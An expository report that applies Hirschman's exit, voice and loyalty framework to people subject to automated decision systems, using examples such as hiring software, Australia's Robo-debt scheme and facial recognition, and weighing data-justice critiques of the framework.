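# Exit, Voice and Loyalty: How People Affected by Algorithmic Systems Can Influence Them

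## What did Hirschman mean by exit, voice and loyalty?

The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) used the terms exit, voice and loyalty to describe how people respond when an organisation they deal with gets worse. He introduced them in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*. Exit means leaving the organisation or ceasing to use its product or service, as when a shopper changes brands or a citizen emigrates. Voice means any attempt to change the organisation's conduct from within instead of leaving, as when a shopper complains to the manager or a citizen votes or joins a march. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and, in Hirschman's account, can encourage voice. Researchers in many fields have since borrowed the terms, and some now apply them to people who live or work under the control of software.

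Hirschman had first-hand experience of both exit and voice. He left Berlin for Paris in 1933, fought in the Spanish Civil War, served in the French army and helped artists and intellectuals escape from occupied France before he reached the United States in 1941. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, a paper on the governance of online communities, speculate that so many forced departures may have given him a longing for voice. The argument itself grew out of his observations about freight transport.

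### A railway that did not improve

In the mid-1960s Hirschman travelled widely to observe World Bank development projects, including one in Nigeria. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew partly out of his field notes from there, according to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. The Nigerian railways were losing traffic to lorries, even for groundnuts, a bulky and cheap cargo that travelled some eight hundred miles from the north of the country to the ports. A railway should have had every advantage on such a haul.

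Textbook economics predicts that customers will leave a bad supplier, which will then lose money and either improve or close. The Nigerian railways kept losing freight to lorries, but they neither improved nor closed.

Hirschman argued that both of the pressures that might have forced a reform had failed together. Lost revenue did not frighten the managers much, because they expected the national treasury to cover the deficit. An angry public with no other way to move its goods might have frightened them, but the shippers who suffered most from bad service, and would have complained the most, had already switched to lorries. Hirschman concluded that the shippers might have got a better railway if they had had no lorries to turn to.

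The Nigerian case depends on two local facts: there was a subsidy, and the people most likely to complain left first. A private company without government money would have been hurt very quickly by losing the groundnut trade. So the case is evidence that exit can fail to correct an organisation, but not of how often it fails. It led Hirschman to ask under what conditions each response works.

### From decline to recovery

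The mechanism starts with a fall in quality. Hirschman assumed that firms, schools, parties and governments are always slipping below the standard they could reach, for reasons that are often accidental and fixable. He also thought that most of them have what he called slack, which Frey and Schneider describe as institutional capacity that an organisation can mobilise in times of difficulty.

Members then react. In the book's words, quoted by Frey and Schneider, exit occurs when "some customers stop buying the firm's products or some members leave the organization", and voice when they "express their dissatisfaction directly to management or to some other authority". Managers notice the fall in revenue or membership, or the complaints, and look for the cause. If they correct it before the money or the members run out, the organisation recovers.

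Any of these steps can fail. Managers may not notice the problem, or may notice but have no reason to care, as in Nigeria. They may care but not know what is wrong, or find out too late. Hirschman was hopeful that managers would respond. According to Public Books, he assumed that governments and firms would heed the people agitating for change in the 1960s. Much of what follows from his scheme depends on that assumption, which did not hold in his own first example.

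Exit takes little effort for customers, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. If sales drop by five per cent, the customers who left may have disliked the price, the product or the queue, or they may have moved house. In an article first published in 1974 under the book's main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the rich detail of voice with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Sometimes managers do not even see a drop in sales. If several suppliers are equally bad, their unhappy customers circulate among them, and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The book describes this under the heading "Competition as collusive behavior".

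Voice is harder to define. In the book, it ranges from "faint grumbling to violent protest", and Hirschman counted a consumer's complaint and a citizen's part in an election as the same kind of act. Frey and Schneider argue that the difference matters because a vote binds the people in charge, while they can ignore a complaint. Both acts have content. For example, a person who complains about a late train can say which train it was.

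Complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money and, unlike leaving, has an uncertain result. If a complaint succeeds, every customer gets the better service, including those who kept quiet, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to complain. Hirschman thought that much of what observers call apathy is this sort of waiting, by people who care a good deal about the outcome.

Hirschman, drawing on the political scientist Stein Rokkan, argued that an organisation can have too little or too much exit and voice. Below some minimum, managers get no feedback and the organisation deteriorates. Above some maximum, it cannot survive, because it disintegrates from too much exit or stops working under the disruption of too much voice. Hirschman offered no formula for the right amount between these limits, and he ended the book by warning of "the inborn tendencies toward instability of any optimal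 mix".

### When one response replaces the other

In the book, Hirschman mostly held that the easier it is for people to leave, the less they bother to object. Latin American governments understood this and long encouraged their opponents to go abroad. Hirschman remarked that the region's generous right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

Two early studies that Hirschman discussed in his later article fit the idea that people use voice less when exit is easier. J. S. MacDonald looked at rural Italy in the decade before the First World War and found that the socialist vote and labour militancy were higher in provinces with little emigration than in those with a lot. In a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents what they planned to do about problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political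 action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, which Hirschman attributed to housing segregation making it harder for them to move. Neither study isolates the effect of exit. MacDonald explained the Italian pattern by differences in land tenure, which could have shaped militancy and emigration separately, and Orbell and Uno recorded intentions rather than actions. Orbell and Uno also found that many people were weighing both options and often preferred exit only slightly. Hirschman inferred that making voice a little more attractive could change a great many decisions.

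The option of exit reduces voice only when people would actually be willing to leave. Hirschman thought Fidel Castro had been lucky that so many discontented Cubans regarded Miami as a possible second home and left instead of opposing the government. Citing the sociologist Ronald Dore, he added that in a country such as Japan, permission to leave would do about as little to restrain protest as permission to commit suicide.

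Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. A complaint from a customer who could leave has more force than the same complaint from one who cannot, because the manager has something to lose. A good alternative thus makes people less likely to use voice but makes voice more effective when they do use it, a tension that runs through the whole book. Exit by some people can also prompt others to use voice. In 1989 growing numbers of East Germans left the country, and their departure brought people who wanted to stay onto the streets to demand change. Hirschman accepted in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together in that case. Hirschman (2008) states outright in *Exit and voice*, an entry in an economics dictionary, that the two are not mutually exclusive.

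### A firm with 1,000 customers

The amount of exit matters. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers who each pay £10 a month. Its costs are fixed at £7,000 a month, and it has £6,000 in the bank. Quality falls, and once the managers know that something is wrong, they need six months to fix it.

| Customers who leave | Monthly income | Monthly result | Warning from sales | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
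| 0 | £10,000 | £3,000 surplus | None | Ample, but nobody knows that repair is necessary |
| 50 | £9,500 | £2,500 surplus | A visible drop of 5% | Ample |
| 600 | £4,000 | £3,000 loss | Unmistakable | Two months, until the reserves run out |

Only the loss of 50 customers gives the firm both a warning and time to act on it. If none leave, the managers see healthy accounts and change nothing. If 600 leave, the managers know at once that the firm is in trouble, but it goes bankrupt four months before the repair is finished. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave promptly and so warn the managers, and inert ones, who stay and keep paying while the managers look for the fault. This conflicts with the usual praise of well-informed shoppers, because if every customer were perfectly alert, the first lapse would bankrupt the firm.

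Voice changes the top row of the table. Suppose nobody leaves, but 60 of the 1,000 customers write to complain. The managers then have a warning, a description of the fault and their full income. This is a better position than any in the table, provided they read the letters and care about the complaints.

It also matters which 50 customers leave. Suppose again that 60 of the original 1,000 would complain if quality fell. If the 50 leavers are a random selection, about three will come from that group, leaving 57 potential complainers. If all 50 come from it, only ten remain. Sales fall by 5% either way, so the managers know they have lost customers, but in the second case hardly anyone is left to tell them why. If a government subsidy then made up the missing £500 a month, the firm would be in the position of the Nigerian railways. Hirschman thought potential complainers often left early,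 since the customers who care most about quality, and often those with the most money, tend to go first.

### What loyalty adds

Hirschman introduced loyalty to explain why voice is not rare where people have somewhere else to go. Voice should be rare there if the best critics are always the first to leave. Loyalty, in a phrase that Frey and Schneider quote from the book, "holds exit at bay and activates voice".

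Loyalty makes leaving feel like a loss, so a loyal member puts up with a decline that would drive away someone less attached. Because loyal members expect to stay for a while, they also have a reason to put some effort into improving the organisation. Hirschman thought that influence and attachment strengthen each other, since a member who has power in an organisation, or merely believes they do, is likely to grow fond of it.

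The choice can be put as a sum. Take a subscriber who must decide once, for the coming year. The service used to be worth 10 to her and is now worth 6. A rival's service is worth 8. Complaining costs her 1 in time and trouble and has a probability *p* of restoring the old quality. Her options are then:

- leave, worth 8
- stay and keep quiet, worth 6
- stay and complain, worth 6 + 4*p* − 1, or 5 + 4*p*

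With no attachment to the firm, she complains only if 5 + 4*p* is greater than 8, so she must think the chance of success is above three in four. Otherwise she leaves. Now suppose she is loyal, and regret would reduce the value of leaving by 3, to 5. Complaining is then her best option if *p* is above one in four. Loyalty therefore leads her to complain instead of leaving when she thinks the chance of success is between one in four and three in four.

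Below one in four, however, the loyal subscriber stays and keeps quiet. Her loyalty has stopped her from leaving but has not led her to complain. Several critics of the book have objected that loyalty can produce this silence, and the objection is serious because managers cannot tell a silent loyal customer from a satisfied one. Whether loyalty helps an organisation to recover therefore depends on whether its members think that anyone will listen. Hirschman's terms do not easily describe a person who is unhappy and does nothing. His 1978 article *Exit, Voice, and the State* called exit and voice the two main "activist reactions to discontent", and later researchers added neglect, in which people stay but withdraw their effort or care.

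Exit still matters when members are loyal. Hirschman held that a loyal member's complaints carry weight because the member could still leave, and that a threat to leave is more impressive when it comes from someone who clearly does not want to go. Staying is not evidence of attachment if leaving is impossible.

### Reception and second thoughts

Frey and Schneider report that economists, whom Hirschman most wanted to persuade, received the book coolly. Gordon Tullock, one of the founders of the economic study of politics, reviewed it in *The Journal of Finance* and described its central concern as "not monumental". But Jon Elster, in the London Review of Books, called it "an instant classic of political science no less than of economics", and according to *The Essential Hirschman*, a collection of his essays, it made him one of the most renowned social scientists in the world. Its popularity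 also attracted suspicion. Barry's *Review Article* (1974) prefaced a detailed critique of the book's internal logic with remarks on the phenomenon of the "in" book. By then the terms were spreading beyond economics, and they eventually reached fields as far apart as migration studies and the psychology of romantic relationships. Frey and Schneider suspect that the scheme's looseness and its wide use are related. Hirschman kept revising his theories. *Tea for One* (1996), a hostile review in The Mises Review of one of his last books, complained that he thought of a qualification to each theory as soon as he offered it.

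Hirschman made the most substantial of these revisions early. By 1974 he had decided that his case for voice had been "too timid" and that he had partly misjudged the costs of exit and voice.

Hirschman had treated voice as a chore that people try to avoid. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, and that working for a cause can be the next best thing to winning it. He expected this to happen where the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands when a food starts to taste worse, for example, but they protest when it becomes a danger to health. He found a recent example among shareholders. The rule on Wall Street had always been to sell the stock if you did not like the management. But when the complaint concerned pollution or racial discrimination,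 as in the "Campaign G.M." of 1970 and 1971, universities that held shares generally kept them and tried to change company policy.

He had also assumed that the producer knows how to do the job properly and has merely become careless, but for many services nobody knows how. Buyers of oranges can tell a sweet one from a dry one, and growers can supply sweet ones. Parents find the quality of day care hard to judge, and the people who run nurseries are often still working out how to provide good care. These producers need educating, and a parent who leaves without a word does nothing to educate them. Hirschman thought a patient with a vague complaint would usually do better to stay with the same doctor and keep talking.

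Finally, Hirschman had assumed that exit costs nothing unless loyalty is present. That is roughly true of buying groceries, but not of a manufacturer that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a special part, since changing suppliers means paying to teach the new one. People and firms in this position stay and argue for reasons other than attachment. The correction matters for the whole scheme because it separates staying out of attachment from staying because leaving is too expensive, which look the same from outside.

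### Terms for automated decisions

All of Hirschman's examples involve a human manager and a member or customer who deals with the organisation directly. Decisions made by software usually involve more parties, and this report uses four terms to describe them. An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or largely by software, such as a credit score or the rejection of a job application. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software to make or support its decisions, and the vendor is the company that builds the software and sells it to deployers.

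Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and the chain interviews nobody who scores under 60. A woman applies for a cashier job, scores 52 and gets a rejection email within the hour. The rejection is an automated decision, and it would still be one if a recruiter had glanced at the score and clicked "confirm". She is the decision subject, the chain is the deployer, and the software company is the vendor. She has bought nothing from the vendor and may not know it exists. She is not an employee of the chain, and when applying for a job she is not its customer either.

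Hirschman's recovery mechanism depends on managers noticing a loss when people leave. If this applicant gives up and applies elsewhere, neither the chain nor the vendor loses any sales. Even people who use a service every day may cause no such loss by leaving. Frey and Schneider point out that users of a commercial social-media platform may pay nothing, while advertisers pay for their attention. A user who quits one of the platform's communities in disgust may even help the company build a more accurate profile of that user for advertisers.

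## Who are the members when an algorithm makes the decision?

Hirschman's customers and members can all end their relationship with an organisation, and the organisation loses something when they do. If someone cancels her chatbot subscription, for example, the company loses her monthly fee. The applicant whom the supermarket's software scored at 52 has no membership to give up, because she was only asking to join the chain, and the chain broke off contact. Exit and voice describe what people do once they are dealing with an organisation, but many automated decisions are about whether to let them in.

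### Four positions

People stand in very different relations to the software that affects them. The table compares four typical cases.

| Person | Whom could they leave? | Whom could they address? | Whose revenue would fall if they left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriber | The AI company | The company's support staff | The AI company's, by one subscription |
| Delivery courier | The platform | The platform's support staff, or a union if there is one | The platform's, but only if no other courier takes the orders |
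| Job applicant | Nobody, though they can withdraw the application | The employer's recruiters, if they answer | Nobody's |
| Benefit claimant | The agency, by giving up the benefit | The agency, an appeal body or an elected representative | Nobody's, and the agency spends less |

The subscriber is closest to Hirschman's customer. The deployer and the vendor are the same company, she can tell when the answers get worse, and she can complain or cancel. If she meets the same chatbot on her bank's help page, she is the bank's customer and would have to change banks to get away from the chatbot. The bank would see a closed account with nothing to connect it to the chatbot, and the chatbot's vendor might not learn that she had left.

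Couriers sell their work to the platform, which earns its money from restaurants and diners. Suppose 100 couriers in a district are waiting for orders that 80 could deliver. The first 20 to quit cost the platform nothing, and those who remain spend less time waiting. The platform starts to lose orders only when the twenty-first leaves. Unlike the 50 customers whose departure served as a warning to the firm in the earlier example, the first 20 couriers to quit cause no loss that a manager would have to explain.

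In the job applicant's case, falling revenue gives no warning at all. The supermarket chain wants good cashiers, so it has some interest in whether the scores are right. But it learns only how the people it hired perform, not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't tell from its records if the program rejects good candidates and passes adequate ones. The vendor knows even less, and its customer, the chain, is satisfied.

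A complaint could supply the missing information, but the applicant cannot complain about software she has never heard of. An ordinary rejection email gives her no reason to suspect that software scored her, and she may well blame her CV or the number of candidates. Citizens have a similar difficulty with the state, as Hintz, Dencik and colleagues observe in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, because they have few ways to understand or influence the introduction of data systems. The applicant is also not part of the relationship between the chain and the vendor, which Hirschman's scheme fits well because the chain can easily put pressure on the vendor by complaining about the program or cancelling the contract.

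A government subsidy protected the Nigerian railways financially when they lost customers, but a benefits agency saves money when a claimant gives up. If the agency's managers judge a new program by how much it cuts spending, they may count the people it drives away as part of its success.

An agency may still pursue claimants after they leave. *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Australian scheme that became known as Robo-debt, in which the federal government used an automated system to find and recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The system relied on average income, which gives wrong results for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second has an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight. If she claimed benefits only in the second half, the average makes her appear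 to have hidden her earnings.

The burden of proof fell on recipients, who had to disprove the debt through cumbersome online portals. Many depended for their income on the agency that was demanding repayment. If they did not respond, the government could take the money from their income or send private debt collectors. According to James and colleagues, it also recovered money from former claimants while their appeals were still under way. These people had left the benefit, but the agency still had their records. The scheme went through several official inquiries before the courts ruled it unlawful.

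### Exit and voice as questions for developers

A person can therefore have a great deal at stake in a system without being anyone's customer or member. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) starts from everyone a system affects, using the OECD's definition of stakeholders, which includes people affected directly or indirectly. The rejected applicant is a stakeholder by this definition, whether or not she knows about the software.

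"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" is a paper on AI safety addressed to the people who build AI systems. It mainly argues that developers cannot settle by mathematics alone what makes a system safe, because the people affected want different things from it. The title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that none is better than or equal to another. Chang had a single person's choices in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choices political. They want developers to set up channels through which people can object, and they treat objections as information developers need. This is close to Hirschman's view of what complaints do for managers.

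They divide the development of a system into four activities, which developers are supposed to revisit as problems come up:

- **Sociotechnical specification:** agreeing what the system is for, whom it serves and who has a say in it.
- **Featurization:** choosing what information the model will take into account.
- **Optimization:** setting the criteria for good performance and testing the system against them.
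- **Integration:** putting the system into use and overseeing how it performs there.

Dobbe and colleagues attach a dilemma to each activity, and the dilemma for integration is exit versus voice. They argue that at this stage the people who build or run the system must at least set out how affected communities can identify, contest and reduce its risks, and who is responsible for any accident. Builders and operators must also work out what power each group would have if the system failed.

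To assess exit, the developers should ask whether people can fully withdraw from using the system or taking part in it, and whether withdrawing carries any risk. They should also ask whether competing products, platforms or systems exist, and whether people who withdraw have assurances about their data and the system's optimisation and certification after they leave.

On voice, developers should first ask whether people can make proposals in a way that turns their concerns into a matter of public interest. They should then check that there are clear channels for proposals, that people can contribute regularly, and that someone considers and tests what they propose. Finally, they should ask whether the organisation keeps people informed.

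The supermarket's program does badly on both lists. The applicant can withdraw only by giving up the job, which may leave her unemployed. Other employers exist, but they may use the same program. She has no assurance about what the chain will do with her score and no way to make proposals. This describes her position fairly, and Hirschman's account of a customer who leaves or complains would not have captured it. The question about data adds to his scheme, because a shopper who changes brands usually ends the relationship entirely, whereas the former claimants in Australia left behind records that the government went on using.

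Dobbe and colleagues also argue that a system's administrators should treat people both as consumers, who can take their business elsewhere, and as citizens, who have a right to dissent. They cite social media as evidence that nobody can keep these roles apart. In their view, people need voice more as they grow more dependent on the platforms and their AI systems, because leaving has become difficult or unlikely.

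That is a claim about what people need, which does not mean they will get it. Complaints carry less weight when they come from people who cannot leave, so growing dependence can weaken voice while making it more necessary. A vote that binds the managers avoids this problem because it does not rely on a threat to leave. The paper's questions about voice do not require anything binding, and a company could satisfy them with a well-run suggestion scheme. Its closing sections go further and call for democratic oversight and dissent that "have the teeth" to deal with new hazards.

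Ideally, according to the paper, anyone could leave a service, but enough people would stay because they believed they could raise concerns. In its example, the operator of a public facial recognition system could preserve exit by giving vulnerable groups a way to opt out. The operator could preserve voice by giving private contractors a standard user agreement that they must pass on to anyone whose data the system will use.

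Both illustrations are weaker than the lists of questions. The software must examine a person's face to determine whether they have opted out, so unless people can avoid the cameras, opting out probably limits only what the operator does with a match. People learn from the agreement that the system exists, which they need to know before they can object, but it gives them no way to object unless someone writes one into it. Dobbe and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and report no trial of it, so it remains unknown whether a deployer who went through these questions would build anything different. They also write, citing Hirschman, that people without meaningful exit or voice may turn to collective action to change who holds power, and they see this in recent campaigns against harmful AI systems.

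### The objection from data justice

Some critics who work on data justice think the pair of options, exit and voice, is itself the problem. Their field studies how data systems affect different groups unevenly, with particular attention to structural inequality. Its researchers use "datafication" to mean turning people's lives into data that organisations collect and act on.

*The politics of data justice* (Akbari, 2024) argues that many participatory remedies for unjust data systems remain within a "neoliberal binary of choice" between exit and voice, and treat the people affected as universal decision-makers whom datafication has left unchanged. Akbari adds that researchers have said little about what participation could mean under an authoritarian government, and that the usual talk of privacy, data protection and digital harms cannot deal with dehumanisation, which Akbari considers integral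 to datafication. Akbari draws on postcolonial theory and on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wrote about teaching oppressed people to reclaim their humanity, and looks for a remedy in that kind of education rather than in better-designed choices.

The most damaging objection to Hirschman is that he assumes a service does not change the people who judge it. In his scheme, people notice that a service has got worse and then decide what to do about it. But a courier judges whether her job is worth keeping partly by the earnings and ratings the platform shows her. A claimant whom a program has marked as a likely fraud may stop asking for things she is entitled to. If an official then consulted her, she might ask for very little, and the official might conclude that she was satisfied.

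Older work on justice supports this. *'Rescuing' data justice?* (Dencik, 2025) draws on the economist Amartya Sen, whose approach starts from what people are actually free to do and be. In that approach, people form their preferences in society, starting from different bodies and different resources. So a deployer cannot simply infer what people want from what they say when asked, or from the fact that they have not left.

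The charge about authoritarian governments is a fairer criticism of the participatory remedies than of Hirschman, who wrote about Castro's Cuba and East Germany and knew that a state might encourage exit to get rid of its critics. People who speak up in a consultation about a surveillance system identify themselves to the government, which is dangerous in a country that imprisons its opponents. "Neoliberal" is also an odd label for Hirschman, who complained that economists paid too much attention to exit and too little to politics.

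Even in democracies, participation often gives people no power to decide. *Dialogues in Data Power* describes citizens' assemblies and juries as a way to give the people most affected by state data systems a voice, but notes that these bodies do not yet give citizens any decision-making power. *Open data meets data justice* (Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan, 2026) looks at schemes in which public bodies publish their data for anyone to reuse. These schemes promise citizens transparency and a voice, but many deliver neither, especially where AI tools are involved.

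Dencik instead criticizes most responses to datafication in Europe for turning a collective problem into an individual or commercial one. European data protection law gives each person rights over her own data. Some campaigners tell companies that ethical AI will appeal to users and give the companies a competitive advantage. That argument relies on exit, because it works only if customers leave unethical companies for ethical ones. It therefore does least for people like the job applicant, who is not a customer and so has no business to take elsewhere.

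The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whose work Dencik uses, argues that individual control would fall short even if everyone had it, because data systems draw conclusions about people from their relations to other people. The interests at stake therefore belong to whole populations. Suppose a vendor trained the supermarket's program on the records of 10,000 past employees. If one of them withdrew her record, the next applicant's score would hardly change. That score would depend mostly on the records of people the applicant has never met, and she has no right to withdraw those.

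Viljoen's answer is democratic governance, meaning collective institutions that can make data systems serve the public. Dencik points to research on workplaces in countries such as Sweden and Germany, where employees have a legal share in company decisions or elect works councils to represent them. These workplaces are much better equipped to deal with the problems that data systems create. Both arrangements are voice in Hirschman's sense, so Dencik's argument is a much stronger objection to individual complaints and opt-outs than to Hirschman's scheme. But it does show that the scheme fails to address an important question, whether the person who objects is the right unit in the first place.

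Individual rights can also serve collective ends. Dencik mentions a Dutch case in which it took campaigning organisations to challenge SyRI, a data system used in welfare, in court. They won on the ground that the system infringed individuals' human rights.

### Refusing the system

James and colleagues go further and argue that people should be able to reject a system outright. Two common responses to governments' use of algorithms are to extend access to digital services and to make the systems more transparent. James and colleagues criticise both for leaving unchallenged the assumption that the system should exist.

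Their example of access is LinkNYC, a network of kiosks that replaced New York's payphones. Its promoters said it would bring free, fast wi-fi to poorer neighbourhoods. The researcher Ben Green has claimed that its real purpose was to collect users' data and make money from it. Whatever the motive, people who cannot afford another connection have little choice but to use the kiosks, and the kiosks also give the operator access to these people.

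James and colleagues use "refusal" to mean joint action, which may require people to stay and make trouble. "Refusal is not absence", they write. Someone who deletes her Facebook account has refused in a sense, but she has done it alone, and Facebook carries on as before. Residents of Toronto acted together when they opposed a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a waterfront district full of sensors. One campaigner spoke of wanting to "put No on the table". The residents worried about privacy, but James and colleagues argue that complete transparency would not have met their objection, which was to a private company taking over so much of the city's life.

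Much of this is voice by Hirschman's definition, because the Toronto residents stayed where they were and tried to change what was going to happen. But they wanted to stop the project, whereas the shippers in Nigeria would have complained to get a better railway. Other kinds of refusal are harder to classify. A person who keeps claiming a benefit but ignores the agency's letters has neither left nor said anything. She looks to an official like someone who has stopped caring, though she may be resisting in the only way open to her.

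Refusal is also risky for the people with most reason to attempt it. The Australians who ignored the letters about their supposed debts could lose part of their income, and James and colleagues accept that people who rely on government services have few chances to refuse. They found no widespread collective refusal of this sort in welfare. The refusals they did find were more often by people with some standing inside an organisation. Google employees protested against the company's military, immigration and policing contracts, and strikes by Swedish workers ended plans to automate decisions about social benefits. These workers were members in Hirschman's full sense. Their employers needed them, so their objections had leverage that a claimant's would have lacked. The data ethics scholar Chelsea Barabas uses Ruha Benjamin's phrase "second-hand refusal" for this kind of action by well-placed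 professionals. It helps only those decision subjects whose cause the professionals happen to take up.

James and colleagues also worry that governments and companies could adopt the language of refusal. If everyone had an official right to say no, officials could blame people harmed by the system for not using that right. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep the option of not designing a system when people continue to disagree about it, but they regard it as an open question whether refusal can bring about a fairer society without other kinds of feedback. If the supermarket chain stopped using its program, it would still need a way to choose its cashiers.

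### Can the terms describe people without choices?

A defender of Hirschman can answer much of this by arguing that his terms describe a situation without prescribing a remedy. A researcher can say that a claimant has no exit without recommending that she be given one, or can show that every option is blocked and conclude that the remedy is a new law, a strike or the end of the program. Hirschman himself used the terms this way when he explained why neither exit nor voice worked on the Nigerian railways, without advising shippers to choose more carefully.

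This reply addresses the charge that the scheme is a theory of consumer choice and explains why the scheme is still useful for the worst cases. The benefit claimant in the table cannot afford to leave, her leaving would save the agency money, and her objections may go unread. Anyone who wants to help her should know this, and asking about exit and voice is a quick way to find it out.

Akbari's criticism is aimed at people who use the scheme to design remedies, and the reply defends them less well. A developer who works through the questions in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* will probably add an opt-out if people cannot withdraw, and a form if they have no channel for proposals. Dobbe and colleagues make the same move from asking whether exit and voice exist to requiring administrators to keep both possible. That may be good advice, but it goes beyond description, and the two headings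 have shaped what counts as a solution. The developer is less likely to suggest that the agency should employ more caseworkers, or that nobody should score claimants at all.

The reply also leaves the point about the chooser unanswered. A researcher who says that someone's exit is blocked has to assume that the person would otherwise want to leave. But the applicant who has never heard of the score has no wish about it, and the claimant who has learned to expect nothing may have stopped wishing for anything. The researcher can record that neither of them left or complained, but the same would be true of two satisfied people. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs evidence from outside the scheme about what people know and how they came to expect so little.

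The charge of dehumanisation is even further from Hirschman's concerns. Even if the applicant had six other job offers and access to a responsive complaints office, she might still object to a chain that reduced her to a number and saw no need to tell her why. She would be objecting to how the chain treated her rather than to a lack of options.

### Systems that were never acceptable

The terms also fit badly because Hirschman studied organisations that had slipped from an acceptable standard, whereas Robo-debt had no good period to go back to. The averaging and the reversed burden of proof were part of the scheme's design. A recipient who proved that her own debt was wrong might get it cancelled, but the method would keep producing wrong debts. Hirschman's managers learn from complaints because they want to run a good railway, but managers of a scheme meant to recover money may treat a complaint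 as one more case to process.

The nurseries in Hirschman's later article may have had no earlier good standard either, but parents and nurseries want roughly the same thing and can find out together what it is. Applicants whom a program rejects may have less in common with the employer who bought it to save time reading applications.

One way to save the scheme is to treat the agency, not its software, as the thing that declined. A benefits office that used to check each case by hand got worse when it began sending automated demands, and it could recover by stopping them. This works only when the old practice was tolerable, and James and colleagues see many government systems as continuing something that was already unjust. On efforts to make such technology more accurate for everyone, they quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means for people to become "more accurately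 identifiable" within unjust social relations.

Her question complicates the idea of quality, on which Hirschman's theory of decline depends. His customers might care about quality to different degrees, but a late train was worse than a punctual one for all of them and for the railway. A police force will say that its facial recognition system has improved when it matches more faces correctly. That is also an improvement for someone the police wrongly match, but someone they already stop every week without good reason may be worse off with a system that always recognises him than with one that often fails to.

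## Who can leave an automated decision system, and who cannot?

A borrower refused by one bank can try another, but someone the police stop every week cannot switch to another police force. Leaving an automated decision system helps a person only if they know the system is in use, have an alternative, can afford it, and suffer no penalty for leaving. The alternative must also not apply the same judgement as the system they left. The table shows how four groups usually fare.

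| Condition | Job applicant | Borrower | Benefit claimant | Person the police stop or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the system | Often not | Usually knows that credit scores exist | Sometimes only when a demand arrives | Often not |
| Has an alternative | Other employers | Other lenders | None for the same benefit | None, short of moving away |
| Can afford it | If savings last through a longer search | If the other lender's interest rate is bearable | Rarely | If they can afford to move |
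| Suffers no penalty | Loses wages while searching | May lack a credit history later | Loses the income | May look suspicious, or break the law by missing court |
| Escapes the same judgement | Not if the next employer uses the same model | Not if lenders consult the same credit file | Not if the agency keeps the records | Not if forces share their data |

People cannot choose to avoid a system if they do not know it exists. More than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Yet applicants have brought few lawsuits over these tools, and experts think one reason may be that many applicants do not know when an employer uses them. People who know they are dealing with software may still not know where it came from. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*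 (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the chains of companies that supply data, models and tools for AI products. It points out that users often see little of what happens further up the chain. An applicant could choose between two employers with different vendors without learning that both vendors had built on the same language model.

Borrowers know more, but looking for other lenders can hurt them. In the United States, several credit applications in a short time can lower a person's credit score. Someone who stops borrowing to avoid being scored builds no credit record, and a lender may later refuse her or charge her more because she has none.

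The lack of alternatives also undermines the claim that people have agreed to these systems. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) consider consent as one thing that could entitle an organisation to hold this sort of power over people. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and to be voluntary it requires reasonable alternatives. They describe three ways people can lack reasonable alternatives. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Every provider in a sector may use automated decisions. Or a provider that doesn't use them may be impractical to reach, such as a public school that admits pupils without an algorithm but is too far away.

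Distance and cost are greater obstacles for people with less money. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that if legitimacy depends on consent, poor and marginalised people will more often be subject to illegitimate systems. They think consent can at best justify systems that decide things people could reasonably do without. Few people can do without a job, so an applicant's click on "I agree" is poor evidence that she accepts the employer's software. A legal right to opt out could give people an alternative that the market does not, provided they can use it safely.

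### The customers who leave first

Hirschman thought that unequal chances of leaving could make a bad service worse for the people who stayed. His best-known example is schooling. The economist Milton Friedman wanted schools to compete for parents, who would pay with government vouchers. According to Magness in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Hirschman replied that vouchers might draw the most quality-conscious parents out of a public school already in decline.

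The same thing can happen without vouchers when parents can pay fees. Parents who have money and care a lot about education move their children to a private school, and the public school loses the people most likely to press for improvement. If the private school then gets worse, its parents have nowhere better to go, so they complain. Hirschman concluded that voice would mostly benefit good schools, and that the gap between the services rich people receive and those everyone else receives would widen.

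He also described a lazy monopolist, who prefers a quiet life to the highest possible profit. If this monopolist had no competitors, every dissatisfied customer would have to stay and complain. A small competitor that takes the most demanding customers costs the monopolist some revenue but removes most of the criticism, and the monopolist may prefer this. The managers of the Nigerian railways were in a similar position.

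The argument assumes that the people who leave would otherwise have used their influence for everyone's benefit. Magness asks what would follow if the parents who left were the most racist ones. This was a real possibility in the American South in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when many white parents wanted segregated schools. Such parents would hardly have advocated for Black pupils if they had stayed. Similarly, a wealthy customer who complains about a bank's chatbot may get a human adviser for herself without any change to the chatbot.

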